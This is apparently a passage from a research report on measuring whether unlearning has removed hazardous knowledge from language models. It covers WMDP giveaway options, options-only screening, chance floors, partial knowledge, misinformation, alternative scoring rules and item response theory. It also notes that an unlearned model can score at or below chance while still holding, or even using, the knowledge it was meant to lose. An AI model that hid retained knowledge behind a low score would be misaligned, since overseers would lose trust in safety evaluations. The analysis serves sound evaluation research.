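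Knowledge can help someone answer a question they can't see, as an example from Ukraine's examination for judges shows. Two of the options are "Perform minor everyday transactions" and "Perform various everyday transactions". The first uses a phrase from the country's civil code, and the second changes one word of it. Someone who knows the code will recognise the genuine phrase even without seeing the question, which is about the rights of children under 14.

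Ovcharov (2026), in *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next*, used 11,990 questions from this examination to test whether deletion works. Always choosing the longest option scores only 28% here, so option length is a much weaker clue than in WMDP biology. Ovcharov then gave Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, the options without the question, in eight random orders. It picked the correct answer 38.3% of the time and was right in all eight orders on 1,419 questions, whereas random guessing would be expected to do so on fewer than one.

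Ovcharov then deleted every question that Haiku had got right at least five times out of eight, along with a few that had too many unreadable answers. This left 8,128 questions, and without seeing them Haiku scored 20.4%. But other models could still find many of the keys:

| Model | Score without the question on the remaining 8,128 |
|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 (used for the deletion) | 20.4% |
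| Llama 3.1 8B | 29.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 32.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 49.3% |
| GPT-5.6 | 51.5% |

Llama's score comes from an extreme letter preference, a tendency to choose a letter or position regardless of what the option says. It chose A for 92% of the questions, and A is correct for 29% of them. A tester can remove the effect of this preference by putting the correct answer in each of the four positions in turn and averaging the results, because a model that ignores the content will then average exactly 25%.

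Four of the eighteen models that took no part in the deletion scored well above what such preferences alone would earn: the three stronger models in the table and GPT-5.4. The other fourteen gained at most about three points from the options beyond what their preferences earned. Ovcharov also tested whether the models had memorised the examination, which is public, by asking them to reproduce a hidden distractor. Gemini and GPT-5.4 sometimes could, but they were no better at picking the correct answer on those questions.

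EleutherAI's 868 questions are probably adequate for the models of seven or eight billion parameters that unlearning studies often use. But there is little reason to expect the questions to be free of giveaways for a frontier model in late 2026, since EleutherAI used much weaker models to find the giveaways. This is a serious problem for tests of hazardous knowledge, because the concern is greatest for the most capable models.

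Deleting questions that can be answered without the knowledge can also make a model that lacks it score below chance. Haiku scores below chance on the remaining questions because the procedure kept those on which its favourite option was wrong. Ten of twelve other models agreed with its choices between 42% and 53% of the time, compared with the 25% expected from unrelated guesses, so they shared some of its mistakes. A developer who screens questions with the base model and then tests the unlearned version would probably see a stronger effect, because the two models are so closely related. The unlearned model could then score below 25% simply because it still favours the same options as the base model.

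Smaller tests are less precise. Sondej and Yang kept only questions with short answers and dropped those with options such as "all of the above", which left 189 on biology and 298 on cybersecurity. *RepSelect* (2026) uses sets of the same size and holds out half of each for evaluation, which gives 95 biology questions and 149 cybersecurity questions. On 95 questions, an accuracy of 25% has a standard error of 4.4 percentage points, though *RepSelect* measures the probability of the correct answer instead of accuracy.

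### Rewriting the options

Ovcharov also tried to repair questions by replacing the distractors with correct answers from other questions, so that every option was genuine law and the key would no longer stand out. Sonnet's score when it saw only the options then fell from 38.6% to 16.8%, well below chance. The key now looked less plausible than the distractors, and anyone who noticed could exploit this by avoiding the most plausible option.

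The format of LEXam, a collection of Swiss law exam questions, worked better. Its questions list several statements and offer options such as "i and iii", which reveal nothing by themselves. GPT-5.6 and Sonnet both scored 22.8% from the options alone, and GPT-5.6 scored 80.8% when it also had the questions. A new hazard test could use this format, although it would not remove cues in the question itself, such as the name of the LibFuzzer setting.

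### Three possible floors

The table compares the possible floors for WMDP biology. The options-only figures for the 868 questions are calculated from EleutherAI's results.

| Floor | All 1,273 questions | 868 questions |
|---|---|---|
| Chance level | 25% | 25% |
| Options only, three large models | 50–55% | 27–34% |
| Filtered models, with the question | 40–41% | 34–35% |

The chance level requires no extra testing and doesn't depend on any model, but it is correct only if a model without the knowledge has no reason to prefer the right answer. The error is easiest to see when nobody could know the answers. TOFU, the unlearning benchmark about invented authors, has multiple-choice questions with several wrong options each. Easley and Farquhar found that Gemma 2 9B scored above 63% before it was trained on any text about these authors. Their printed example has six options, so blind guessing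 would score 17%. The question is how a writer uses her Chilean background, and several of the wrong options are worded as incorrect or unrelated to Chile.

An options-only run takes little compute and reveals such flaws, but its score is a poor floor for an unlearned model. The three large models that scored 50–55% had never undergone unlearning, so their scores include whatever knowledge of biology helped them recognise the correct answers. The score also depends on the model's capability and leaves out cues in the question. Running the unlearned model without the questions avoids the first two problems, though damage to the model would lower that score as well.

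A reference model's score is the closest estimate of the floor the developer needs, because it includes the effects of giveaways, cues in the question and harmless knowledge for a model as capable as the one under test. The floor will be too high if the filter misses hazardous documents, and too low if it removes too much ordinary biology. Training a reference model is also expensive. EleutherAI trained its models under a computing contract worth $476,000, and their scores can't simply serve as the floor for a larger model that is better at spotting cues. Any single floor is also an average over very different questions, so item response theory estimates one for each question.

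The choice of floor can reverse the meaning of a result. Zephyr-7B scored 31.2% on the biology questions after RMU. With a floor of 25%, the model still seems to have the knowledge to answer 8% of the questions and needs more unlearning. But EleutherAI's filtered models, which are about the same size, scored 40–41%. If Zephyr's floor is similar, RMU has already pushed the score too low, and further unlearning would do more damage. The comparison is rough because the models had different training data.

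EleutherAI compared the filtered models more directly with the unfiltered model after circuit breaking, a method that, like RMU, disrupts a model's internal processing of hazardous text. Circuit breaking lowered accuracy on the 868 questions to slightly below that of the filtered models. In a separate test, each prompt included a passage containing the answer. The filtered models did well, but models with circuit breaking often still failed. Their low WMDP scores are therefore probably due partly to an impaired ability to use biological text, not just to missing knowledge.

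## Partial knowledge and misinformation

The correction for guessing assumes that a model either knows an answer or picks blindly among all the options, so it doesn't cover partial knowledge or false beliefs. Kanzow expects most people who sit an examination to have at least some partial knowledge, and a model that has lost one fact may well keep related ones. For example, a test might ask in which city Antonio Stradivari made his violins, with the options Vienna, Cremona (the correct answer), Venice and Milan. A model that knows only that he worked in Italy can rule out Vienna and guess among the other three. Another model might be certain, wrongly, that he worked in Venice.

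### Ruling out distractors

A respondent who rules out m of the three distractors and guesses among the remaining options answers correctly with probability 1/(4 − m). This probability is 33.3% after ruling out one distractor, 50% after two and 100% after all three.

Suppose a model can rule out one wrong answer on every four-option question and guesses among the other three. It scores 33.3%, which becomes (0.333 − 0.25)/0.75, or 11%, after correcting for guessing. A model that knows 11% of the answers and guesses blindly on the rest also scores 33.3%.

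Running more tests of the same kind would not distinguish these two models. Shuford and Massengill (1966), in *The Effect of Guessing on the Quality of Personnel and Counseling Decisions*, considered a respondent who knows a share p of a large pool of questions and guesses the others with success rate θ. If the tester draws questions at random from the pool, the number of correct answers follows a binomial distribution with success rate p + θ(1 − p). This rate is one third for both models, so their scores follow the same distribution. Shuford and Massengill conclude that nobody can work out the extent of guessing from the scores alone.

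In a companion report from the same year, Massengill and Shuford (1966), in *A Logical Analysis of Guessing*, give a formula for respondents with a mixture of states. With four options it is:

expected number correct = K₁ + K₂/2 + K₃/3 + K₄/4

K₁ is the number of questions on which the respondent favours the key. K₂, K₃ and K₄ count the questions on which the respondent thinks the key ties for best with one, two or all three distractors, respectively. Questions on which the respondent prefers a distractor add nothing. K₁ includes every question with even a slight preference for the key, because forced choice records only the favourite.

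Suppose a model ranks the key first on 50 of a thousand four-option questions, ties it with one other option on 100, with two others on 300 and with all three others on 400, and ranks a distractor first on the last 150. If it picks at random among tied options, its expected score is 50 + 50 + 100 + 100 = 300, or 30%. The correction converts this to 67 known answers, though the model ranks the key first on only 50 questions. Massengill and Shuford point out that the correction is exact only if every guess is blind, the respondent is never misinformed, and luck is average. They call such situations "very rare".

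The RMU model that Łucki and colleagues tested scored 29.9%, for a corrected score of 6.5%. A model could reach that score without knowing any answers, by ruling out one distractor on 59% of the questions or two on 20%. EleutherAI's strongly filtered model scored 34.68% on the 868 questions left after the giveaways were removed, slightly more than it would get by ruling out one distractor on every question.

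### What a user could get from each model

On the WMDP biology questions, 11% is about 141 answers. A model that knows them outright could probably state many of them to anyone who asked, and a whole project might depend on one of them. If a model can only rule out a wrong option, someone has to supply the options first. Asked where Stradivari worked, such a model could say "in Italy", which is correct but may not be specific enough.

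However, knowledge spread thinly over many steps can be more dangerous than complete knowledge of one. Suppose someone is restoring an old violin in ten steps, each with four candidate methods, one of them right, and finds out only at the end whether every choice was correct. There are 4¹⁰ possible combinations, about a million. If a model rules out one wrong method at every step, 3¹⁰ combinations remain, or about 59,000, compared with 4⁹, or about 262,000, if it identifies the right method for one step and gives no help with the other nine.

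If the restorer can check each step separately, neither model helps much. The restorer needs an average of 25 attempts without help, 20 with the model that rules out one method per step, and 23.5 with the model that knows one step. How much help a given corrected score represents therefore depends on whether the user already has good candidate methods, can test them, and is stuck on one particular step.

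### Misinformation can cancel knowledge

Misinformation is a settled preference for a wrong option. A model that knows nothing about a question still gets it right a quarter of the time, whereas a misinformed model always gets it wrong. If a model knows a share k of the answers, is misinformed on a share w and guesses blindly on the rest, then:

accuracy = k + (1 − k − w)/4

corrected score = k − w/3

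Three questions on which a model is misinformed therefore cancel one that it knows. A model that knows a quarter of the answers and is misinformed on the rest scores 25%, which the correction turns into zero. This model would know the answers to 318 of the WMDP biology questions. It would pass an equivalence test with a limit of 5% known answers, although it knows five times that share.

Such a model is a poor source of information for most purposes. Three in four of its answers are wrong, it states them as confidently as the correct ones, and asking again doesn't help because it gives the same answers. But someone with enough expertise to check the answers, or with another source to compare them against, could identify the quarter that are correct, so a developer would not want to release the model just because it scored at chance.

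A score well below chance usually implies a minimum amount of misinformation. The model that scored 15% on one group of questions after a layered variant of RMU must favor a distractor on at least 40% of that group, unless letter preference or bad luck explains the score. A score of exactly 25% implies no minimum.

Unlearning could plausibly produce misinformation. NPO lowers the probability of the original answers, and if it lowers it too far, the model may come to favour a distractor. The model might then be using the hazardous knowledge to answer wrongly, since it has to recognise the correct answer to avoid it consistently. Training on falsehoods doesn't reliably make models favour wrong answers, though, since it often raised the scores of EleutherAI's filtered models.

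Misinformation also comes in degrees. Strashny (2002), in *A New Scoring Algorithm for Multiple-Choice Tests*, rates knowledge of a question from −1 (certain of a wrong answer) through 0 (no preference) to +1 (certain of the right one). At +2/3, a respondent on a four-option test has ruled out two distractors and answers correctly 50% of the time. At −2/3, the respondent has ruled out two options, either of which could be the key, and answers correctly 17% of the time. Mild misinformation is therefore easy to miss, because it lowers the success rate only eight percentage points below the 25% expected from guessing, whereas the same degree of knowledge raises it by 25 points.

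A single answer is weak evidence of which state produced it. Strashny calculates that if knowledge, ignorance and misinformation are equally likely beforehand, a correct answer makes knowledge 80% likely and a wrong answer makes misinformation 57% likely. There is no good reason to assume equal odds after unlearning. Chernoff (1962), in *The Scoring of Multiple Choice Questionnaires*, instead estimates the odds from how many people answered correctly. The same reasoning, applied across questions to the RMU model, attributes only 22% of its correct answers to knowledge, and even this estimate assumes that the model either knows the answer or guesses blindly.

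### Eliminating options and trying again

In 1965, the mathematician Bruno de Finetti wrote, "Partial knowledge exists. To detect it is necessary and feasible." *Objective Assessment of Subjectivity* (2004) takes this passage as the rationale for asking students how certain they are. Psychologists had already begun to build tests to detect partial knowledge by 1965.

In the elimination method of Coombs, Milholland and Womer (1956), examinees strike out every option they think is wrong. On a four-option question, they gain one point for each wrong option they strike out and lose three if they strike out the correct one. Someone who knows that Stradivari worked in Cremona strikes out the other three cities and scores 3. Someone who knows only that he worked in Italy strikes out Vienna, the only option outside Italy, and scores 1. Someone who is certain that he worked in Venice strikes out two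 wrong options and the correct one, and scores −1.

With the three-point penalty, striking out an option at random earns 3/4 × 1 − 1/4 × 3 = 0 points on average, because three of the four options are distractors. An examinee who wants the highest expected score should strike out every option that seems less than 25% likely to be the key. *MCQ – Oust the Incorrect*, a note in *Rasch Measurement Transactions*, describes a simpler version that gives one point for each distractor struck out, but zero for the whole question if the examinee strikes out the key. A guesser's expected score then depends on how many options they strike out, as the follow-up note *More "Oust the Incorrect"* explains. With four options, striking out two at random earns an average of one point out of three.

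In subset selection, examinees instead mark the smallest group of options that they believe contains the key. If they gain one point for including the key and lose a third of a point for each distractor they include, their score is one third of their elimination score. The person who knows that Stradivari worked in Italy marks Cremona, Venice and Milan, and scores 1 − 2/3 = 1/3.

A third approach lets examinees answer until they are correct. Suppose the correct answer earns three points on the first attempt, two on the second, one on the third and none on the fourth. Someone who has ruled out Vienna is equally likely to need one, two or three attempts, and scores 2 on average. A blind guesser averages 1.5. Someone who is wrongly certain that the answer is Venice, and has no view on the other cities, averages 1.

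This method can reveal knowledge that forced choice misses. A model that ranks the key second on every question would have an accuracy of 0% under forced choice, but with this method it would select the key on the second attempt every time and average 2 points. Its ranking shows misinformation, because one distractor is above the key, and partial knowledge, because the other two are below it.

### Assigning probabilities to the options

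Elimination treats each option as either possible or impossible. De Finetti and several other researchers independently developed ways of asking for a probability for each option instead. *Admissible Probability Measurement Procedures* (Shuford, Albert and Massengill, 1966) brought this work together and extended it. Suppose someone gives Cremona 50%, Venice 30%, Milan 15% and Vienna 5%. The tester then needs a rule that turns these numbers into a score.

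The obvious rule, awarding the probability that the examinee gave to the key, rewards exaggeration. An examinee who reports these probabilities honestly expects a score of 0.5² + 0.3² + 0.15² + 0.05² = 0.365. Claiming to be 100% sure of Cremona raises the expected score to 0.5. Shuford and Brown (1974), in *Rationale of Computer-Administered Admissible Probability Measurement*, explain this by imagining that the examinee has 100 points to place one at a time. Every point earns most on the likeliest option, so the examinee should put them all there, and the tester learns no more than from an ordinary forced choice.

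Under a proper scoring rule, examinees get their highest expected score only by reporting the probabilities they really hold. Two well-known examples are the logarithmic and quadratic rules. If r₁ to r₄ are the reported probabilities and r is the one given to the key, the scores are:

logarithmic score = ln r

quadratic score = 2r − (r₁² + r₂² + r₃² + r₄²)

Let p₁ to p₄ be the examinee's actual beliefs. Under the quadratic rule, the expected score is:

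2Σpᵢrᵢ − Σrᵢ² = Σpᵢ² − Σ(rᵢ − pᵢ)²

The examinee controls only the last term, the squared distance between the report and the beliefs. This term has its minimum of zero when the report matches the beliefs.

Under the logarithmic rule, an examinee who believes p and reports r has an expected score of Σpᵢ ln rᵢ. The gain from reporting r instead of p is therefore Σpᵢ ln(rᵢ/pᵢ). Since ln x is never greater than x − 1, this gain is at most Σpᵢ(rᵢ/pᵢ − 1) = Σrᵢ − Σpᵢ, which is zero because both sets of probabilities add up to 1. Equality holds only when x = 1, meaning rᵢ = pᵢ, so examinees lower their expected score by reporting anything other than their actual beliefs.

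Shuford and Brown rescale the logarithmic rule so that complete uncertainty scores zero. With four options and a range setting of 100 points, the score becomes 50 × log₁₀(4r), where r is the probability given to the correct answer. They also suggest a minimum probability of 1% for every option, because otherwise someone who gave the correct answer zero probability would lose infinitely many points. The highest score is then about 29 and the lowest about −70. The person who leans towards Cremona expects 5 points from reporting honestly and −20 from claiming as much certainty as the rule allows.

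With more than two options, the logarithmic rule is the only proper rule whose score depends only on the probability given to the key. Under the quadratic rule, the score also depends on how the examinee spreads the remaining probability. If two examinees both give the key, Cremona, 50%, the one who puts the other 50% on Venice scores 0.50, and the one who divides it equally among the three distractors scores 0.67.

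The table shows the average score for the Stradivari question under each method, rescaled so that full knowledge scores 1 and ignorance scores 0. The logarithmic row uses the 1% minimum.

| Method | Knows it is Cremona | Only rules out Vienna | Has no idea | Certain it is Venice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forced choice, corrected for chance | 1 | 0.11 | 0 | −0.33 |
| Elimination | 1 | 0.33 | 0 | −0.33 |
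| Subset selection | 1 | 0.33 | 0 | −0.33 |
| Answering until correct | 1 | 0.33 | 0 | −0.33 |
| Quadratic rule | 1 | 0.11 | 0 | −1.67 |
| Logarithmic rule | 1 | 0.20 | 0 | −2.37 |

The scoring methods differ in how much credit they give for partial knowledge. Under the logarithmic rule, a model that can rule out one distractor on every question scores almost twice as high as a model that knows 11% of the answers, which fits the example of the violin restorer with a million combinations to try. The quadratic rule and forced choice both give the two models the same score.

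The methods also differ in how well they expose misinformation. The model that knows a quarter of the answers and is certain of a distractor on the rest averages zero under the first four methods, −1.0 under the quadratic rule and −1.5 under the logarithmic rule. With elimination, a tester could still detect the problem from individual answers, because an ignorant model would strike out nothing and this one strikes out three options every time. With answering until correct, the tester could not detect it if the model guesses blindly after its first mistake, because the model would then find the key on the first, second, third and fourth attempts equally often, like a model that guesses from the start.

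In *The effect of misinformation, partial information, and guessing*, Frary (1980) analysed expected scores under six scoring methods. Misinformation always led to a lower expected score than complete ignorance, but the size of the penalty depended on the method and the kind of error. Some methods penalised every kind equally. One gave the largest penalty to examinees who believed a particular wrong option, and two gave it to those who were sure only that the correct answer was wrong. Elimination scoring follows the last pattern, since an examinee who eliminates only the correct answer loses three points, while one who eliminates everything except one wrong option loses only one.

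A measure of confidence alone would not detect misinformation. Shuford and Brown note that entropy, the standard measure of uncertainty in information theory, is zero both for someone certain of the correct answer and for someone certain of a wrong one.

### What happened when people used these methods

In *Alternative Response and Scoring Methods for Multiple-Choice Items*, Poizner, Nicewander and Gettys (1978) controlled how much their test-takers knew. They gave 507 psychology students a test with five options per question on obscure subjects, such as the life of the physiologist Charles Sherrington. Each student received a fact sheet with just enough information to rule out one, two, three or all four distractors on the questions that counted. A third of the students chose one answer, a third assigned probabilities, and a third ranked the options from best to worst.

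In each group, 9% of the students had enough information to determine the answers. If the others had used their fact sheets perfectly and guessed among the remaining options, the group choosing single answers would have averaged 49%. The usual correction for guessing, adjusted for five options, would convert that score to an estimate of 36% known answers, four times the true share.

Probabilities and rankings both gave more reliable scores than single answers, meaning they reflected differences between students more and random variation less. A further experiment with ordinary vocabulary questions had the same result.

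Ben-Simon, Budescu and Nevo (1997) made a larger comparison in *A comparative study of measures of partial knowledge in multiple-choice tests*, trying seven methods on tests from four subject areas and judging the results by six criteria. Examinees used the special features of the methods surprisingly often, but no method was uniformly superior, and which worked better depended on the subject. Stronger examinees were on average better judges of their own knowledge and could therefore gain more from these methods, so the scores partly measure self-knowledge as well as knowledge of the subject.

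Practical success hasn't made the methods common either. In *Partial Credit in Answer-Until-Correct Multiple-Choice Tests Deployed in a Classroom Setting*, Slepkov and Godfrey (2019) say that letting students answer until correct improves learning and makes partial credit easy to give, but they describe its classroom use as extremely limited.

### Which difficulties carry over to models

Many of the problems arise because people have to be instructed and persuaded. Poizner and colleagues needed four pages of instructions to explain probability scoring, and they warn that misunderstandings can add more error than the extra detail removes. A cautious examinee may refuse to strike out an option that is probably wrong, because a mistake loses three points, or may move every probability closer to 25% to avoid the heavy logarithmic penalty. Competition can also distort the answers. Shuford and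 Brown point out that a student competing for a single prize wants the highest score in the class, which may require riskier answers than maximizing the expected score.

A tester can directly read the probabilities a model assigns to the answer options, so the score doesn't depend on how the model interprets instructions or responds to penalties. If the tester instead asks the model to strike out options or state its confidence, an unlearned model may do badly because unlearning damaged its ability to follow instructions.

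Poor calibration remains a problem in either case. Shuford and Brown check people's probabilities by taking all the options to which a person gave, say, 70% and counting how many were correct. If the share is well below 70%, the person is overconfident. A proper scoring rule penalises overconfidence but doesn't correct it, and a model's probabilities can be wrong in the same way. Unlearning might also flatten them towards 25% without removing what the model knows, so a low logarithmic score on the correct answer could reflect lost confidence rather than lost knowledge.

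None of these methods shows where a preference comes from, either. A model that rules out Vienna using the fact that Stradivari was Italian gets the same credit as one that rules it out because the option is worded oddly. If suppressed knowledge no longer affects the model's preferences among the four options, elimination, repeated attempts and probabilities will all fail to detect it.

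## Item response theory with a guessing parameter

The methods so far apply one floor to a whole test, either the 25% expected from blind guessing or a reference model's score. But the chance of getting a question right without knowing the answer varies from question to question. Suppose a question asks which animal's gut makers traditionally used for "catgut" violin strings, with the options cat, sheep, rabbit and deer. People who don't know that the answer is sheep will often choose cat, so they are right less than a quarter of the time. They are right much more often on the earlier question about spruce, where the correct answer is the longest and most specific option. Item response theory (IRT), a family of statistical models from educational testing, can give each question its own floor.

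### The three-parameter model

IRT predicts how likely a particular respondent is to answer a particular question correctly. *Learning from Crowds with Unsupervised Item Response Models* (2026) credits the version with guessing to Birnbaum (1968). It is known as the three-parameter logistic model, or 3PL:

P = c + (1 − c)/(1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the respondent's ability in the tested subject, usually scaled to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The other three numbers describe the question. Its difficulty, b, is on the same scale as ability. Its discrimination, a, controls how steeply the probability of a correct answer rises as ability passes b. The guessing parameter, c, is the probability that a respondent of very low ability answers correctly.

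On a question with a = 1, b = 0 and c = 0.25, a respondent with an ability of 2 has a 91% chance of answering correctly. The chance is 62.5% at an ability of 0, halfway between 25% and 100%, and 34% at an ability of −2. It never falls below 25%, however low the ability.

The three-parameter model (3PL) is the know-or-guess formula with two changes. The fraction 1/(1 + exp(−a(θ − b))) replaces k, the share of answers known, and depends on both the respondent and the question. The guessing parameter c replaces 1/C, so it can differ between questions. Setting c to zero gives the two-parameter model (2PL), and also giving every question the same discrimination a gives the one-parameter or Rasch model.

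### A floor for every question

Guessing parameters can vary widely between questions on the same test. Wang and Bao (2010), in *Analyzing Force Concept Inventory with Item Response Theory*, fitted the 3PL to 2,802 university students' answers to 30 questions about basic mechanics. Each question has five options, so the chance level is 20%. The fitted guessing parameters range from 2% to 34%, and 21 of the 30 are below 20%.

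The low values make sense because the test's distractors are common misconceptions about force and motion. A student who has learned no mechanics chooses the answer that seems intuitively right rather than picking at random. Wang and Bao read a guessing parameter near zero as a sign of a strong distractor. Giveaway questions push c above the chance level.

The 30 guessing parameters average 14.5%, so a student of very low ability would get about 4.3 questions right, compared with 6 for a blind guesser. The usual correction gives a student with 20% correct a score of zero, but with a floor of 14.5%, the same student appears to know about 6% of the answers. On WMDP, which has many giveaway questions, the usual correction probably overstates knowledge instead.

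### Imprecise results for ignorant respondents

Even with the right floor for each question, a multiple-choice test measures weak respondents badly. Statisticians express this through Fisher information, which measures how much an answer narrows down the respondent's ability. For a right-or-wrong answer, it equals the squared slope of the curve divided by P(1 − P), the variance of the answer. Writing Q for 1 − P, the slope of the 3PL curve is aQ(P − c)/(1 − c), so:

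information = a²(Q/P)((P − c)/(1 − c))²

The table gives the information from one question with a = 1, with and without guessing.

| Ability minus difficulty | Chance of a correct answer (c = 0.25) | Information, c = 0.25 | Information, c = 0 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +3 | 96% | 0.033 | 0.045 | 1.3 |
| 0 | 62.5% | 0.15 | 0.25 | 1.7 |
| −1 | 45% | 0.088 | 0.197 | 2.2 |
| −2 | 34% | 0.028 | 0.105 | 3.8 |
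| −3 | 29% | 0.0056 | 0.045 | 8.0 |

Guessing barely reduces the information a question gives about strong respondents, who rarely need to guess. For a respondent whose ability is three units below the question's difficulty, it cuts the information by a factor of eight, because about five in six correct answers are lucky. Unlearning is meant to produce this kind of respondent, so the test is least precise at the ability levels the developer most needs to measure.

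The information from each question adds up, and the standard error of the ability estimate is roughly 1 divided by the square root of their sum. Suppose a test has 1,273 questions, as many as WMDP biology, all with a = 1, b = 0 and c = 0.25. The standard error is 0.07 for a respondent with an ability of 0 and 0.37 for one at −3. Measuring the weaker respondent as precisely as the stronger one would take about 34,000 such questions.

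Easier questions would help, since a question is much more informative when its difficulty is close to the respondent's ability. But easy questions on a hazardous subject tend to cover textbook material that the developer wants the model to keep.

These figures also depend on the tester knowing c exactly. The respondent at −3 has an expected score of 28.6%, which is 3.6 percentage points above the 25% floor. If the average guessing parameter were actually 28.6%, the same score would mean no knowledge.

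### Why the guessing parameter is hard to estimate

Only respondents with very low ability provide much information about c. To estimate it for one question with a standard error of five percentage points, a tester would need about 75 respondents who know nothing about the answer. The average student in Wang and Bao's sample got more than half the questions right, so few students had such low ability, and the low end of the fitted curves is partly extrapolated. Traxler, Henderson and colleagues (2018), in *Gender Fairness within the Force Concept Inventory*, report that another group analysed the same physics test with a different method and found very small guessing parameters. They suggest that the 2PL, which has no guessing parameter, may suit the test better.

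Large examinations have far more respondents than studies of language models do. Ormerod and Kim (2026), in *Multimodal Item Parameter Estimation using Simulated Response Probabilities*, used 13.88 million student responses to 4,848 mathematics questions, an average of about 2,860 per question. Adding questions doesn't make up for having few models. In the simulations of *An Interpretable and Scalable Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models* (2026), more questions mainly improved the estimates of ability, while better estimates of the questions' parameters required more models.

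The effective size of a sample can also be smaller than the number of models in it. *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?* (2026) used 1,000 models from a public leaderboard, but they represent only 50 combinations of model family and size.

Even unlimited data may not settle the value of c, because different values can predict exactly the same answers. The algebra is simplest when every question has a discrimination of 1. Write t for exp(θ) and β for exp(b). The probability of a wrong answer is then:

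1 − P = (1 − c)β/(t + β)

Adding a small number δ to every respondent's t and subtracting it from every question's β leaves the denominator unchanged. If each c also changes so that (1 − c)β stays the same, every respondent has the same chance as before of answering each question correctly. The table shows three versions of one question, each with an average and a weak respondent.

| | δ = 0.1 | δ = 0 | δ = −0.04 |
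|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing parameter | 17% | 25% | 28% |
| Average respondent's ability | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Weak respondent's ability | −1.9 | −3.0 | −4.6 |
| Average respondent's chance of being right | 62.5% | 62.5% | 62.5% |
| Weak respondent's chance of being right | 28.6% | 28.6% | 28.6% |

No set of answers could show which of these versions is correct. The average respondent's ability is nearly the same in all of them, but the weak respondent may have some knowledge or almost none, depending on the version.

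Maris and Bechger (2009) pointed out this ambiguity for questions of equal discrimination, and San Martín and colleagues later argued that the full 3PL also has an identification problem. Testers can get a single answer by assuming that abilities follow a normal distribution, since the shift changes the distribution's shape. The value of c then depends on that assumption, which is more plausible for thousands of students than for a collection of language models. Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026) point out in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?* that AI models' abilities may be skewed or clustered. They simulated 18,000 conditions and found that the methods fast enough for large benchmarks can give unreliable results about individual questions when there are few models or their abilities are not normally distributed.

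Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, work around the problem in two stages. They first estimate the abilities of 114 models with c fixed at the chance level. They then hold those abilities fixed and fit each question separately, letting c vary. This gives definite values, but any error from the first stage carries over to them, and that stage assumes the chance-level floor that a developer may want to check.

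A tester also cannot easily judge the guessing parameter, c, by reading the question. Ormerod and Kim trained a language model to imitate the answers of students at twenty levels of ability. On new questions, its predictions correlated at 0.85 with the fitted difficulty but at only 0.48 with the fitted c. The typical error in c was nine percentage points.

### Skilled guessing and tempting distractors

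The 3PL gives everyone the same chance of guessing a particular question correctly, but respondents differ in how well they guess. San Martín and colleagues proposed letting the guessing probability rise with ability:

P = k + (1 − k)g

Here k is the probability of knowing the answer and g the probability of guessing it otherwise, and both depend on ability. For unlearned models, it would make sense for k to depend on knowledge of the hazardous subject and g on general skill. An unlearned model should have lost the knowledge but kept the skill. It could then use clues in the options that a weak model would miss, so the right floor for it is higher than a guessing parameter fitted on weak models. IRT can handle several abilities. *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026), for example, gives each model a list of abilities and each question a weight for each ability.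 Separating knowledge from skilled guessing would still require models that have one without the other, such as EleutherAI's filtered models.

The 3PL also treats all wrong answers alike. Bock (1972) instead modelled the choice among all the options. As *HITSnDIFFs* (2024) explains, each option in Bock's model has its own discrimination, so some distractors can attract stronger respondents than others. Thissen and Steinberg (1984) added a group of respondents who don't know and guess. In Ormerod and Kim's version of their model, the probability of choosing option k is:

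Pₖ = (exp(aₖθ + bₖ) + dₖ)/(1 + Σ exp(aⱼθ + bⱼ))

The 1 in the denominator stands for the guessers, and dₖ is the share of them who choose option k. These shares can differ between options, so the model can also allow for a preference for certain letters or for an option that looks right.

Suppose that for the catgut question the exponent is 2θ for sheep and θ + 1 for cat, that only guessers choose rabbit or deer, and that guessers choose all four options equally often.

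| Ability | Sheep (correct) | Cat | Rabbit or deer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely low | 25% | 25% | 50% |
| −3 | 22% | 34% | 44% |
| −1 | 18% | 59% | 23% |
| 1 | 48% | 48% | 3% |
| 3 | 88% | 12% | 0% |

Accuracy first falls as ability rises, because a respondent has to understand the word "catgut" to be misled by it. The 3PL cannot reproduce this, since its curve never goes down. The example also shows how a model could score below 25% without having learned to avoid the correct answers. A model that has lost its knowledge of violin strings but still understands English could score 18% on questions like this one.

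Fitting such curves takes even more data than the 3PL. A four-option question has 11 free parameters instead of three.

### Item response theory on AI benchmarks

In 2026, many researchers applied IRT to tests of language models, often to shorten the tests or find faulty questions. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues fitted the 2PL to the replies of 192 models on eight safety benchmarks (*Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, 2026). For several benchmarks, about ten questions could replace the full set when each was chosen based on the previous answers.

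Land and Bikel used a four-parameter version, which adds a ceiling on the probability of a correct answer, to look for wrong answer keys in seven benchmarks. If stronger models are less likely to choose the keyed answer, the key is probably wrong. According to a check by strong language models, 95% of the 200 most suspicious questions were mislabelled. This screen would be useful for a hazard test, because losing the knowledge can raise a model's score on a question with a wrong key.

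Researchers disagree about whether to include guessing. *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (2026) adds a guessing parameter to the one-parameter model for multiple-choice benchmarks. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that the 3PL fitted better than the 2PL on only one of eight benchmarks by a standard criterion, and on none by a stricter one. But they scored written replies, where lucky guesses are much less likely than with four listed options.

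Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026), in *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, used the 2PL and the 3PL separately to pick the most informative half of the questions in open-ended and multiple-choice benchmarks. On open-ended mathematics problems, the two selections had a median overlap of 0.92 on a scale from 0 to 1. On multiple-choice questions from MMLU, the overlap was 0.59, so guessing affects which questions seem most informative. The guessing parameters were only moderately stable between translations of the same MMLU questions, with an average rank correlation of 0.36, compared with 0.51 for difficulty.

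The parameters also depend on who answered the questions. Taschetto and Fileto, in *Evaluating Large Language Models through Multidimensional Item Response Theory*, scored language models with parameters that Brazil's education authority had fitted to human candidates in a national school examination. This saves the work of testing many models, but different questions may be hard for models and for people. Säuberli, Frassinelli and Plank (2025), in *Do LLMs Give Psychometrically Plausible Responses in Educational Assessments?*, compared 18 language models with curves fitted to American school pupils and found generally low correlations. On some history questions for nine- and ten-year-olds, some models were more confident in the right answer when the question was harder for the children.

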